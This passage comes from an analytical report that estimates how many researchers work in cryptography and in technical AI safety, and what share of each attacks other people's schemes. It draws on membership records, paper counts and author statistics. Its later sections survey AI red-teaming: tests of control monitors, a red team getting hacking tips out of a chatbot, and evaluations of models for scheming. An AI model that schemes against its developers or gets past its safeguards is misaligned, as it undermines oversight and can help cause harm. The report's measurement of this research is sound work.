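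The best clue to the number of cryptographers in companies is again the 2019 jump in IACR membership. The IACR gained 700 to 900 members in a year by including one symposium with many practitioners, and not everyone in industry attends conferences. Brian LaMacchia, the treasurer, said at the May 2025 board meeting that industry was among the communities that "do not publish much", and he hoped that more side events would attract them. A guess of 1,000 to 5,000 company cryptographers worldwide fits this. The lower end is roughly the size of the 2019 jump, and the only evidence for the upper end is that many large technology, payment and chip companies need cryptographers.

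### The 35,000 people in a leaked budget

The largest figure given for cryptography comes from a secret American intelligence budget that Edward Snowden, a former contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked. *The Washington Post* published parts of it in August 2013. The budget listed about 35,000 staff and $11 billion a year for the Consolidated Cryptologic Program. That staff was fifteen times the membership of the IACR at its 2019 peak, and if all 35,000 were cryptanalysts, every other figure in this comparison would be negligible.

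Many of the people on the payroll of the American cryptologic programme were not cryptographers. In American government usage, "cryptologic" work covers all of signals intelligence, which means intercepting and making sense of other people's communications, as well as protecting the government's own. The programme paid for the NSA and related units in the armed forces, which need linguists, analysts, radio operators, engineers, system administrators and managers. Much of what they intercept is unencrypted or is obtained through a stolen key or a compromised computer, so nobody has to break a cipher to read it.

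That September, Schneier pointed out that 4% of the budget, about $440 million, went to "research and technology". If the same share of the 35,000 staff worked in that category, a rough estimate would be 1,400 people. This could be too high, because the research must have included computing, electronics and other subjects besides cryptanalysis. It could also be too low, because codebreakers who worked on particular targets may have been paid from operational budgets. Research money also buys equipment, so the share of staff may differ from the share of money.

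Other governments publish even less. Britain, China, Russia, Israel and France all have agencies that break codes, and estimating the worldwide total means multiplying an uncertain American figure by an unknown factor. It seems plausible that 1,000 to 5,000 government researchers worldwide design schemes or look for weaknesses in them, but I wouldn't put much weight on either end of that range.

### Why secret attackers add little to public confidence

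Government cryptanalysts may include some of the best attackers in the world, but their failure to break a scheme gives the public reason to trust it only if the public would have heard about a successful attack.

Suppose a scheme has a flaw, and a group of attackers has probability *p* of finding it. If they find it, they publish with probability *r*. Outsiders then hear of the flaw with probability *pr* and hear nothing with probability 1 − *pr*. If the scheme is sound, they hear nothing for certain. Silence therefore multiplies the odds that the scheme is sound by

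1 / (1 − *pr*).

If an academic group has *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.9, its silence multiplies the odds by 1/0.19, or about 5.3. If an equally skilled secret agency publishes only 5% of what it finds, its silence multiplies them by 1/0.955, or about 1.05. These values are invented, but even a perfectly skilled agency's silence (*p* = 1) changes the odds little unless the agency publishes a good part of its results.

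Competent attackers tested the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, against an important attack, but for more than a decade the public gained no confidence from their work. IBM's designers and the NSA both knew about this attack, differential cryptanalysis, which follows how small changes in a message affect its encrypted form. IBM strengthened the cipher against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the method secret. Outsiders knew the NSA had been involved in the design, and many suspected it of weakening the cipher. The public could see how well DES resisted the method only after Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed the story in 1994.

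In 2003 the US government approved AES, the successor to DES, for its own classified information. This is some evidence in favour of AES, because the approval would have been reckless if the government's cryptanalysts had known a practical attack. The NSA's promotion of a random number generator called Dual EC was weaker evidence of security. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that whoever chose the generator's constants could have built in a back door, and the US standards agency dropped it after the 2013 leaks.

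This is why the National Academies base confidence in a scheme on *public* analysis. Government staff should therefore count towards the number of attackers, A, only in proportion to the share of their work they publish, which is small on any likely estimate. Company researchers should be discounted in the same way but by less, as should the safety staff of AI companies when they test a method internally and don't publish the result.

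### Ranges for each group

| Group | Range | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| IACR members, August 2019 | 2,326 people | the association's records |
| IACR members, 2025 | 2,000–3,000 people | judgement, from older records, votes and a survey |
| Research time of the 2025 members | 1,300–2,200 FTEs | calculation, with a guess that non-students work half time on research |
| Company cryptographers | 1,000–5,000 people | guess |
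| Government researchers who design or attack schemes | 1,000–5,000 people | guess, scaled from one leaked US budget |

The rows can't be added together because many company cryptographers and some government researchers are also IACR members. The IACR rows are the best starting point for counting cryptographers whose work the public can check, although they leave out academics who publish on cryptography without attending IACR conferences.

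## Both fields counted from papers and authors

Most cryptographers and alignment researchers write papers, so a count of authors should include many people whom membership lists and staff tallies miss. The same method also works for both fields. But it requires first deciding which papers belong to each field, which is fairly easy for cryptography and very hard for alignment.

### A year of cryptography papers

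Most new cryptography papers appear on the Cryptology ePrint Archive (ePrint), which the IACR runs. IACR's *All papers in 2025* lists 2,337 papers. The archive goes back to the 1990s and held 28,277 papers in October 2026, according to IACR's *All papers*. Papers from 2025 make up 8% of that total, more than twice the average year's share. ePrint's editors screen papers but don't referee them, so the count includes work that conferences later reject.

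Conference submissions have grown similarly. Eurocrypt 2025 received 624 submissions and accepted 123. Ten years earlier, Crypto received 266 submissions, then a record for either conference, and accepted 74 (Gennaro and Robshaw, 2015, *Crypto 2015 Program Co-Chairs Report*). If the two conferences are treated as interchangeable, submissions grew by about 9% a year. Abdalla (2025), the IACR's president, told members that Crypto 2025 had set another record and that the three general conferences together received more than 1,500 submissions a year. He also asked members how they would run a conference that received 1,200 submissions and accepted 250, five to ten years from now. Eurocrypt would reach 1,200 submissions in that time if it grew by 7% to 14% a year.

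More submissions don't necessarily mean more cryptographers. Authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference, where it is counted again and new reviewers review it from the beginning. Partly for this reason, the IACR asked its members whether to merge the three conferences' proceedings. Submissions have doubled since 2015 but attendance at Crypto certainly has not, so the average cryptographer may be listed as an author on more papers.

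### Which papers count as AI safety

Alignment has no equivalent of ePrint, so anyone who counts its papers must first decide which ones belong to the field. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025, an annual survey of the field, covers only technical work on the safety of future general AI. It leaves out policy, misuse and general tests of capability, according to its *Methodology* page.

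The compilers searched the preprint site arXiv for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, covering the year to 30 November 2025. They added every paper by about 120 known safety researchers, every post on the Alignment Forum, the posts about AI on the discussion site LessWrong, and links from newsletters, Twitter and conference pages. This produced about 3,300 candidates. A language model discarded irrelevant links and sorted the rest by research agenda, but it missed things, so the compilers went through the remaining links by hand. They kept about 800, although the page elsewhere gives the number as 700.

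The 2024 edition had about 300 links and the 2023 edition about 200. The compilers think the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to 360. Most of the increase must therefore come from the compilers searching harder, as they partly acknowledge. The review also contains some errors. A researcher whose group appears in it complained that the three titles listed for the group matched no real papers and looked as if a language model had invented them.

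Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted conference papers instead. They took 102,329 papers published at twelve AI conferences since 2020, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and then used a language model to remove papers that didn't belong. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. The count omits the 2025 papers from ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest conferences, because they were not yet available.

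For a different count, a language model used titles and abstracts to classify every paper accepted at ICML, NeurIPS and a third large conference, ICLR. It found 370 safety papers in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone had 999, before NeurIPS had taken place. The line between safety papers and others is again approximate, but errors in drawing it are unlikely to explain so steep a rise.

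The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". Besides alignment, this includes robustness, explainability, bias, human-computer interaction and the testing of deployed systems. It usually excludes philosophical arguments about fairness, research agendas and most work on privacy.

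To apply the definition, CSET staff first labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, such as the presence of certain keywords, and kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it selected were about safety. ETO used these rules to label a much larger set, trained a classifier on that set, and ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its database. Individual articles can easily be misclassified, and ETO asks readers to treat its totals as estimates.

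ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* covers 2019–2024 and attributes 11,829 safety articles, or 21%, to American organisations, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The Chinese figures (6,772 articles and 12%) imply the same total.

Depending on the boundary, cryptography therefore produces either three times as many papers as AI safety or a quarter as many:

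| Comparison | Cryptography | AI safety | Cryptography papers per AI safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ePrint in 2025 and the Shallow Review | 2,337 | about 800 | 2.9 |
| Three general conferences in each field, 2025 | about 315 accepted | 744 accepted | 0.4 |
| ePrint in 2025 and an average year of ETO's articles | 2,337 | about 9,400 | 0.25 |

The figure of 315 is based on an assumed 1,500 submissions and the 21% acceptance rate in Abdalla's example. It leaves out the IACR's specialist conferences, so the ratio of 0.4 is too low for the field as a whole. The ratio of 2.9 is too high, because it compares nearly everything that cryptographers post with a list that its compilers cut down from 3,300 candidates. ETO's category is so broad that its count is a poor measure of alignment research. Work on bias and fairness alone could account for a large part of it, since Roytburg and Miller found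 slightly more papers on ethics than on safety.

### Turning papers into people

Counting people from papers means choosing a period, removing duplicate names, setting a minimum number of papers, and allowing for people who work on the field only part of the time. The IACR's database of its publications doesn't give a headcount directly. Its *Collaboration between authors* ranks the people with the most co-authors (Yuval Ishai leads with 183) but doesn't give the total number of authors. The cryptography figure below is therefore this report's own estimate from a list of names.

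The counts are for 2025. dblp's *IACR Cryptology ePrint Archive, Volume 2025* (2025) lists each paper's authors. The first hundred papers have 361 names, an average of 3.6 per paper. At that rate, the whole year's papers have about 8,400 names.

The 361 names in the first hundred papers belong to about 333 people, 27 of whom appear more than once. One is listed as both Mikhail Kudinov and Mikhail A. Kudinov, so a program that compared spellings would probably count him twice. The name Wei Wang is on a 2025 paper about attacking a hash function and on another about anonymous credentials, and the program would count one person even if they are two different people.

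Far more names repeat over a whole year. For each name on one of the first hundred papers, the same person appeared on an average of 0.16 of the other 99. At that rate, the person would appear on 3.8 of the year's other 2,336 papers. The true number is probably lower, because people often post related papers together, as the four people who wrote papers 99 and 100 did. Ignoring repeats that close together reduces the estimate to 2.2. So a name picked at random from the year's papers belongs to someone with roughly three to five papers, including that one.

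The average author has fewer than that, because prolific people fill more of the places. How many fewer depends on how unevenly authors share the papers. One common description is Lotka's law, under which the number of people with *n* papers is proportional to

1 / *nᵃ*.

A value of *a* = 2.35 partly fits ten years of the *Journal of Cryptology*. If that value holds for ePrint and nobody wrote more than about 20 papers, ePrint had about 4,800 different authors in 2025. Fitting another standard curve, the logarithmic series, to the repeated names gives 3,500 to 4,500. The sample is only a hundred papers from one January, so the real number could easily lie outside this range.

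### One paper or three

The minimum number of papers a person must have written to be counted changes the total more than anything else in the conversion. Roytburg and Miller counted 20,690 people who wrote at least one of the safety or ethics papers in their dataset, but only 4,564 who wrote two or more. Among authors who matched only safety keywords, the number falls from 9,634 to 1,233, or by 87%. That figure exaggerates the drop, because a safety author whose second paper is about ethics moves into a mixed category. With the mixed authors included, the number falls from 13,426 to 3,561, or by 73%.

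They give no figure for a three-paper threshold. The two curves used for ePrint, fitted to their counts, suggest that 6% to 10% of all their authors, or about 1,300 to 2,000 people, would meet it.

The Shallow Review is the closest match in time to the ePrint data, covering almost the same twelve months. Nobody seems to have counted how many people wrote the work it links to. Roytburg and Miller's sample has 3.2 different authors per paper, which would give about 2,600 people for the review's 800 links. Many of the links are forum posts, which often have a single author, so a cautious lower figure is 1.5 people per link, or 1,200 people. The table applies the shares from the conference papers to both ends of this range. All its figures are estimates, and the last column compares the geometric midpoints.

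| Minimum papers in the year | Cryptography (ePrint) | Technical AI safety (Shallow Review) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3,500–4,800 | 1,200–2,600 | 2.3 |
| Two | 1,400–1,800 | 260–570 | 4 |
| Three | 700–1,000 | 75–250 | 6 |

Raising the minimum from one paper to three removes about four fifths of the cryptographers and more than nine tenths of the safety researchers. Part of this difference is probably real. Cryptography is an older field with settled research groups. Orr Dunkelman and Nathan Keller, for example, have written 45 papers together in the IACR's venues alone. The number of conference papers on safety doubled in a year, so that field must have many newcomers.

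But the ratio of 6 is probably too high. The Shallow Review's compilers discarded three quarters of their candidates, so someone with three safety papers may have only one on the final list. The borrowed shares also come from selective conferences, where getting a second paper accepted is harder than posting one on ePrint. Those shares cover almost six years, though, which gives people more time to write a second paper than the single year in the table.

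### Why there are more authors than full-time researchers

Author counts exceed FTEs in both fields, mainly because they include people who appear on only one paper. The fifth ePrint paper of 2025, a study of cryptocurrency users in Bangladesh, has six authors who may never publish in cryptography again. One paper in the IACR's database has 32 authors, all of whom count as cryptographers if the minimum is one paper.

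Other people divide their time between fields. *Wiretapping LLMs*, a 2025 ePrint paper on spying on people's use of language models through network traffic, has five authors. They count as cryptographers here, and would also count as safety researchers under a wide definition of AI security. Overlap like this is more common within machine learning, where one researcher can publish on making models faster and on making them harder to misuse in the same year.

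Counting authors miscounts students in both directions. It includes a master's student who helped with one paper and then left research, but omits a doctoral student who contributed a full FTE that year and published nothing.

A crude correction is to weight people by output. Suppose someone with one paper in the year spent a quarter of that year on the field, someone with two papers spent half, and someone with three or more spent 80%. These weights are guesses, but using the same ones for both fields keeps the comparison fair. With them, the ePrint authors amount to about 1,600 to 1,850 FTEs and the Shallow Review's authors to about 400 to 850.

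The cryptography figure falls within the 1,300 to 2,200 FTEs estimated from IACR membership. For technical AI safety, the author figure is lower than the 550 to 1,500 estimated from staff lists, although the ranges overlap. One would expect a shortfall if much safety work never appears in a public list of papers.

### Work that never becomes a paper

AI companies leave some of their safety work unpublished. Their engineers train and test new models, and the public may see only a few paragraphs about it in the report that accompanies a release. The Shallow Review uses only public information and separately lists organisations that are active but published nothing technical that year. No author count includes these organisations' staff. Government agencies and companies also do unpublished cryptography work, but this comparison already counts only cryptographers whose work the public can check.

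Forum posts, a normal way to publish in alignment, distort the count differently. Some contain as much research as a conference paper. Roytburg and Miller leave out posts and preprints, so they miss people who publish only in those forms. The Shallow Review gives a post that took an afternoon one link, the same as a paper that took a year.

Counting authors only from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers would make it seem that almost nobody works on AI control, which tries to keep an AI system safe to use even if it is working against its developers. The classification of papers from these conferences put only nine in this category over eight years, while the Shallow Review lists 22 outputs on control for a single year.

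### The ratio between the fields

On the narrow boundary, cryptography has about 2.3 authors for every author in technical AI safety (range 1.3 to 4). Correcting for part-time work raises the ratio to about 3 (2 to 5), compared with 1.9 (0.9 to 4) from staff and membership figures. Alignment in the narrow sense made up 28% to 60% of technical AI safety on McAleese's list. If only alignment is counted, the corrected ratio rises to about 7, compared with 4.6 from staff and membership figures.

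The two methods roughly agree, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because both could miss the same people and give estimates that are too low. The Shallow Review starts from forums and researchers that the AI safety community already knows, and McAleese started from the community's organisations.

Of the 954 safety papers from ICLR and ICML in 2026 with available full text, only 150 had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder. The search missed some links, perhaps a tenth of them, but most of the papers clearly came from elsewhere. Some of their authors do work that anybody would call alignment, while others study narrow problems that only a broad definition would include. ETO's *Documentation* explains that ETO's safety labels also work with OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, so it would be possible to count authors across the broader literature. At 3.2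 authors per article, ETO's 56,000 articles would have about 180,000 authors, far too many to be a useful estimate of the number of alignment researchers.

A reasonable estimate is therefore 2 or 3 cryptographers for each technical AI safety researcher, counting only people whom the safety community would recognise as its own. If university researchers who occasionally publish a safety paper also count, the two fields could be about the same size, or AI safety could already be larger. Cryptography is ten times as large as technical AI safety as a whole only if the minimum is three papers a year and the lowest estimate for AI safety is right.

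## Cryptographers who attack other people's schemes

Most of these cryptographers spend their time building systems rather than attacking them. One page of IACR's 2025 listing has 100 consecutive papers, mostly from August. More than half propose a new scheme or protocol, or a faster version of an old one, and most of the rest present proofs, software or circuit designs. Eleven clearly attack someone else's scheme.

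That count comes from reading the abstracts, because there seems to be no official figure. ePrint has a category called "Attacks and cryptanalysis", but the annual listing doesn't show which papers are in it, and no yearly total appears to be public. Even a total would need correcting, because authors choose the category themselves and could use it for an attack on a microchip or on their own earlier design.

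### Sorting papers by what they attack

For this count, each paper falls into one of four classes based on its main result: attacks on someone else's scheme, attacks on an implementation, analysis of the authors' own scheme, and everything else.

In one paper, Beierle and Felke attack Pesto, a public-key scheme that three other people proposed in the *Journal of Cryptology* in 2025. Pesto's public key is a set of polynomial equations that look random, and only the owner of the secret key should be able to solve them. Beierle and Felke found how to construct an equivalent secret key from the public one. Their attack breaks Pesto for every practical choice of its parameters.

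Some attacks target a scheme's implementation rather than its design. Michael Yonli's 2019 paper in the Cryptology ePrint Archive recovers an AES key from the power consumption of a small microcontroller. The method needed far fewer measurements when it followed several bits of the computation instead of one. The attack did not weaken AES itself, but it was a concern for anyone using that chip.

Designers sometimes attack their own work. In 2024 Nitaj and Seck proposed a variant of RSA with a modulus of the form N = *pʳqˢ*. They showed that an attacker could factor N if the private key was too small, but their argument didn't cover the simplest case, N = *pq*. Rahmani and Nitaj attacked that case in a paper that IACR (2025) announced in May. Rahmani didn't help design the scheme, but this report puts a paper in the own-scheme class if at least one of its authors did.

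Everything else includes papers such as DAWN, a new encryption method with ciphertexts as short as 436 bytes. It also includes proofs that a design resists attack, even those that use the tools of cryptanalysis, such as Beyne, Leander and Schütt's proof about a variant of AES. One paper in the August sample criticises another over credit, without attacking its scheme. In it, Cong Ling argues that the main ideas of a recent paper on lattices had already appeared in 2014.

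Six of the 100 papers are borderline. Four improve the known methods for solving hard mathematical problems that many schemes depend on. One of these, *AGB 2.0*, lowers the estimated security of published parameter sets by up to 6 bits and puts one set, used in the Wolverine protocol, 7 bits below its 128-bit target. However, the paper is mainly about the underlying problem. The other two find a fault in an earlier design, but much of the work in each is on a replacement. For example, Chou, Wu and Chou found that an attacker could impersonate people in a quantum signature scheme for voting, and built a new voting system.

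### The attack share in four samples

If *p* is the share of attacks in a sample of *n* papers, the usual 95% margin is

*p* ± 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Attacks make up 11 of the 100 papers, or 11% ± 6 points. Counting the borderline papers as attacks raises the share to 17% ± 7 points. The true margin is probably wider, because the formula assumes a random sample and these papers came out within a few weeks of each other. The formula also doesn't account for mistakes in sorting the papers.

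Three more samples help check the result, although their papers were sorted mainly by title. Cryptology ePrint Archive's *Listing for 2026* supplies 163 consecutive papers, numbers 486 to 648. The first 85 titles in Crypto 2025's *Accepted papers* represent a general conference. SAC's *Accepted papers* lists the 29 papers of Selected Areas in Cryptography 2025, a smaller conference where attacks are common. All the counts in the table are this report's own.

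| Sample | Papers | Attacks on another's scheme | Borderline | Attacks on an implementation | Own scheme or everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ePrint, August 2025 (abstracts) | 100 | 11 (11%) | 6 | 1 | 82 |
| ePrint, 2026 (titles) | 163 | 9 (6%) | 16 | 8 | 130 |
| Crypto 2025 (titles) | 85 | 5 (6%) | 6 | 2 | 72 |
| SAC 2025 (titles) | 29 | 7 (24%) | 3 | 4 | 15 |

Only seven of the 11 attacks in the August sample are clear from the paper's title. *Password-Hardened Encryption Revisited*, for instance, sounds like a modest improvement, but it reports extracting passwords within seconds from a commercial product meant to protect them. If titles reveal attacks at the same rate in the 2026 sample, the nine attacks found there suggest a true count of about 14, or 9%, which is close to the 11% from abstracts.

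A few papers could also be misclassified because attackers rarely mention in an abstract that they helped design the target. Seck, one of the two designers of the RSA variant, published an attack in 2026 on "an RSA variant" based on the same kind of curve. The title doesn't make clear whose variant it is, so the table lists the paper as borderline.

The two conferences differ by a factor of four. The attacks at Crypto include one on a shortened version of the hash function SHA-512 and one on XCB, a method for encrypting disks. The attacks at SAC include a break of the Twinkle encryption scheme and a practical attack on every version of the HPPC signature scheme. Another SAC paper, *Impossible Differentials Automation*, names no target in its title, but its abstract in Cryptology ePrint Archive's *All papers in 2024* reports improved attacks on two ciphers, LBlock and HIGHT.

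If borderline papers and implementation attacks are also counted, almost half of SAC's papers attack something, compared with 15% of the Crypto sample. The ePrint share is a much better guide to the whole field, because SAC accepted only 29 papers in a year when ePrint posted more than 2,300.

ePrint has a newer problem that could distort the share. In October 2025 the IACR board heard that editors had rejected half of the latest round of submissions because AI tools had produced them, and that such papers were getting harder to recognise. Any that slipped through are in the denominator. If most of them propose new schemes, which seems likely but is only a guess, the attack share among genuine papers is a little higher than 11%.

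### From papers to people

Suppose an attack paper takes as much working time as any other paper. With the earlier range of 1,300 to 2,200 FTEs for academic cryptography, and its midpoint of about 1,700, the number of attackers is then

A = 1,700 × 0.11 ≈ 190 FTEs.

Combining the low ends of both ranges gives about 65, and combining the high ends gives about 370. Including the borderline papers raises the central figure to about 290.

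The assumption about working time is hard to check. The 11 attack papers average 3.8 authors, compared with 3.6 for ePrint papers in general, so their teams seem to be about the same size. Attacks would take up 6% of the field's time, or about 100 FTEs, if an attack paper took half as long as another paper, and 20%, or about 340 FTEs, if it took twice as long.

Many more than 190 people take part. If 11% of ePrint's papers are attacks, it had about 257 attack papers in 2025, with about 980 names on them. Those names belong to about 400 people if they repeat as often as names do across ePrint, and to nearly 1,000 if none repeat. Each person would then spend between a fifth and a half of their research time on attacks.

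Most published attacks seem to come from people who also design schemes, although full-time attackers certainly exist. The 11 attack papers in the samples have 41 different authors, and at least four of these people also have a paper on the same page that proposes a new construction. Bart Preneel, the former IACR president, has four papers in the two ePrint samples. Three build something or make it faster, and the fourth attacks PhotoDNA, a program that recognises known images. Takanori Isobe co-wrote attacks on the social network protocol Nostr and the hash function SPONGENT, and also co-designed a new family of ciphers called Dialga.

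### Attacks that add little scrutiny

Every attack has the same weight in the figure of 190 FTEs, but many stop far short of breaking the scheme that people use. One of the 11 papers finds collisions in RIPEMD-160, an international standard hash function, but only for versions with up to 44 of its 80 steps, and only when the attacker can choose the function's starting state. Another recovers keys for 5 and 7 rounds of the cipher Aradi, which has 16. Results like these are useful because they measure how much safety margin is left, and each one builds on the last. They are also the only successes available against a strong cipher.

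Other attacks succeed completely against schemes that hardly anyone was going to use. In a paper announced by IACR in October 2025, Aghayev and Rahmani showed how to forge unlimited signatures in a recent scheme that its designers believed could withstand quantum computers. Rafiee and Abri found that FairShare, a system for sharing data from industrial devices, lacks the fairness its designers claimed. These papers stop people from adopting bad designs, but they don't increase confidence in AES.

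At least three of the 11 concern products or protocols in real use: the password product, Doctolib and Nostr. Doctolib is a healthcare platform with more than 90 million users in Europe. The cryptographers who examined it concluded that its protocol for sharing medical documents doesn't give the protection they would want, though they worked from public descriptions, so the product itself could differ. They also proposed a simple change and proved that it would fix the problem. Nostr had 1.1 million registered users when Isobe and his colleagues showed that a malicious user could forge and sometimes read encrypted messages.

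Attackers also concentrate on techniques that have worked before. In 2019 Aron Gohr trained a neural network to help break 11 of the 22 rounds of a small cipher, SPECK32. According to a survey in Cryptology ePrint Archive's *All papers in 2024*, Google Scholar listed 238 publications citing his paper by February 2025. Of these, 71 focused on the same kind of neural network, which is a lot of effort on one technique for a field of this size.

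Some people also wrote several of these papers. David Gerault co-wrote that survey, one of the 11 attacks from August, the SAC paper on LBlock and HIGHT, and a 2026 paper on the cipher Ballet. Meiqin Wang co-wrote two of the 11. This overlap doesn't change the number of FTEs, but it means that far fewer than ten independent teams may have studied a scheme with ten attack papers.

Some published attacks are wrong. researchr, an index of computer science papers, lists a 2025 article by Tezcan, Leander and Hadipour that, according to its subtitle, uses graphics processors to correct earlier cryptanalysis of Ascon, ChaCha and Serpent. Attacks on strong ciphers often need more computation than anyone can carry out, so cryptanalysts estimate the amount needed without running the whole attack. The same small group also has to spend time checking these estimates.

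### Scrutiny that leaves no attack paper

A cryptanalyst can spend three months on a scheme, get nowhere and publish nothing. The failure is some evidence that the scheme is secure, but outsiders can't tell a scheme that twenty people failed to break from one that nobody examined. No survey of these failures seems to exist, so examples can only illustrate the gap between attempted and published attacks, not measure it.

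Let *a* be the fraction of attack time that leads to a paper, and *b* the same fraction for all other work. If attacks make up a share *p* of papers, their share of working time is

*s* = (*p*/*a*) / (*p*/*a* + (1 − *p*)/*b*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50% of the time spent on attacks leads to a paper, compared with 80% of the time spent on other work. Attacks would then account for 11% of papers but 17% of time, and the estimate of 190 FTEs would rise to about 280. If attackers and designers fail equally often, no correction is needed. Attackers probably fail more often, because a designer whose first idea doesn't work can usually change the design, whereas an attacker can't change the target.

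Designers also test rival schemes, sometimes because a competition gives them a reason to, and may report the results in only a paragraph of a design paper. One example in the August sample is a system for private cryptocurrency payments that regulators can audit. Its designers argue that a competing system, AuditPCH, lets the operator identify users without anyone else's consent. The sorting rule places their paper in the "everything else" category because its main result is the new system. We don't know how many hours they spent examining AuditPCH.

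The count also misses people who check proofs, for a similar reason. The August paper on two constructions, STH and EDM, describes an example. In 2010 Mandal and colleagues published a security bound for a simple way of combining two random permutations. Five years later Mennink and Preneel found a flaw in the analysis and gave a slightly weaker bound. Bhattacharya and Nandi published a much stronger bound in 2018, and Gunsing and colleagues then found a mistake in that analysis too. Both errors left published bounds unproven, and finding them didn't require breaking the construction.

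The corrections for time and for hidden work both raise the estimate, and the crowding and weakened targets don't change the number of hours. An estimate of 200 to 300 FTEs is therefore easier to defend than one of 100, as long as it counts all time spent attacking, including time spent on targets that don't matter.

### How many specialists there are in a narrow area

Even among 200 attackers, very few might be able to attack a particular kind of scheme. Many of the newer public-key methods use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Others use isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. Attacking either kind takes years of specialised mathematical study, so presumably only a small share of attackers can do it. No cryptanalyst seems to have published a count for either kind.

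The closest statement of this kind is about image encryption, a separate field with its own habits and journals. A 2018 abstract indexed by openaccess.click states, without giving numbers, that chaos-based image encryption has attracted a great deal of interest while research on breaking it has been relatively inadequate. The researchers had just broken one of these methods and had an obvious interest in presenting such work as scarce.

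The samples give a rough idea of how many people work on attacking lattice schemes. Across the two ePrint samples and Crypto, 30 people wrote nine papers on better ways to solve the problems behind these schemes or to estimate how hard those problems are. Two of the nine papers come from largely the same group, which uses machine learning. All five people who wrote the 2026 paper had also worked on the 2025 one.

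The ePrint samples include six of these papers. At that rate, ePrint would have had about 53 in all of 2025, written by between 90 and 210 people, depending on how often the same authors appear on more than one paper. Because this estimate is based on only six papers, it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It also includes people who wrote a single paper on the subject, so the number of established specialists must be lower.

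Work on isogenies looks more lopsided. At least 12 papers in the four samples build isogeny schemes, speed them up or study the mathematics behind them. Only two papers, by five people in total, appear to look for weaknesses. Andersch, Pilaszewicz and Margraf showed that a quantum computer could efficiently break an encryption scheme that Koshiba and Takashima had proposed as partly resistant to quantum computers. Özbay Gürler and Struck wrote the other paper, *How (not) to Build Identity-Based Encryption from Isogenies*. Isogeny designers surely probe one another's work as well, but on this evidence more people are likely to imitate a new isogeny scheme than to attack it in its first year.

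## Alignment researchers who attack other people's proposals

Alignment researchers use the word "red-teaming" for several kinds of adversarial work, only some of which a cryptographer would call cryptanalysis. The share of alignment researchers who attack other people's proposals is about 5% or about 30%, depending on which kinds are counted. No archive of alignment papers has a category for attacks, so both estimates below start from lists of what people work on and then correct for work that doesn't attack anyone's scheme.

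### Four activities called red-teaming

Breaking a proposed alignment method is the closest match to cryptanalysis. Examples include Barnes and Christiano's counterexample to debate and the tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute runs on control monitors, which watch an AI system at work and are supposed to notice if it tries to do harm. The institute's job advertisement *Control Red Team* states that whether such measures would catch a capable model "remains largely untested".

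Other red teams try to break the safeguards meant to stop a deployed model from helping with things like hacking or weapons. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, then told the company. This resembles an attack on a commercial product that uses encryption, and people disagree about whether it tests alignment.

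The argument for counting attacks on a model's safeguards is that safeguards have designers who claim they work, and anyone can check whether the model gave the forbidden answer. Most alignment proposals are less clear-cut. The argument against is that a successful attack shows only that people can misuse one product. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still have goals its developers never intended, and one that complies could have no worrying goals. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is inconsistent on this question. It excludes misuse from its scope, but many of the papers it lists under red-teaming are about getting past safeguards.

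A third group measures what a model can do. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests AI systems "to understand the full extent of their current capabilities". People confuse it with Anthropic's similarly named Alignment Stress-Testing team. According to a reply in the forum discussion *Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science, Finetuning, and Alignment Stress Testing*, the stress-testing team works on "empirically demonstrating ways in which Anthropic's alignment strategies could fail".

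Most capability tests don't attack anyone's safety claim. They are a bit like measurements of how fast the best computers can factor large numbers, which designers of cryptographic schemes need but which don't break any scheme. The exception is when a safety claim depends on the model being unable to do something. If a company argues that its model is safe because it can't carry out a cyberattack, a test in which the model carries one out refutes the argument.

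Finally, some people criticise research plans in writing, without running experiments. Cryptographers do something similar when they find a mistake in a security proof. Many alignment plans exist only as prose, so critics can attack them only with arguments, and readers can disagree for years about whether an argument succeeded. It seems fair to count a written critique if it identifies a definite failure, such as a false step or a counterexample, and to leave out general doubts about whether a plan will work.

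The estimates below therefore count attacks on methods and on safeguards, with safeguards separated where the data allow it. They leave out capability measurement.

### An estimate from the staff tally

McAleese's 2025 tally of 620 FTEs gives each organisation a single label. Three organisations come under evaluations. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, has 31 FTEs. Apollo Research has 19 and tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal while pretending to comply. The AI Security Institute has 50. Five more groups come under AI security: Palisade Research and Realm Labs with 6 each, and Lakera, Virtue AI and Gray Swan AI with 3 each, or 21 in all. Together they make

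(31 + 19 + 50 + 21) / 620 = 121 / 620 ≈ 20%.

This count includes many people who don't attack anyone's scheme. METR mostly measures capabilities. The AI Security Institute's whole Red Team is "about a dozen people", according to a job advertisement that closed on 30 September 2026, so about three quarters of the institute's 50 FTEs probably do something else. The two numbers are a year apart, and the institute may have grown in between. Some of the security groups also sell protection, so some of their staff build defenses. Removing METR and keeping only a dozen people at the institute leaves 52 FTEs, or 8%.

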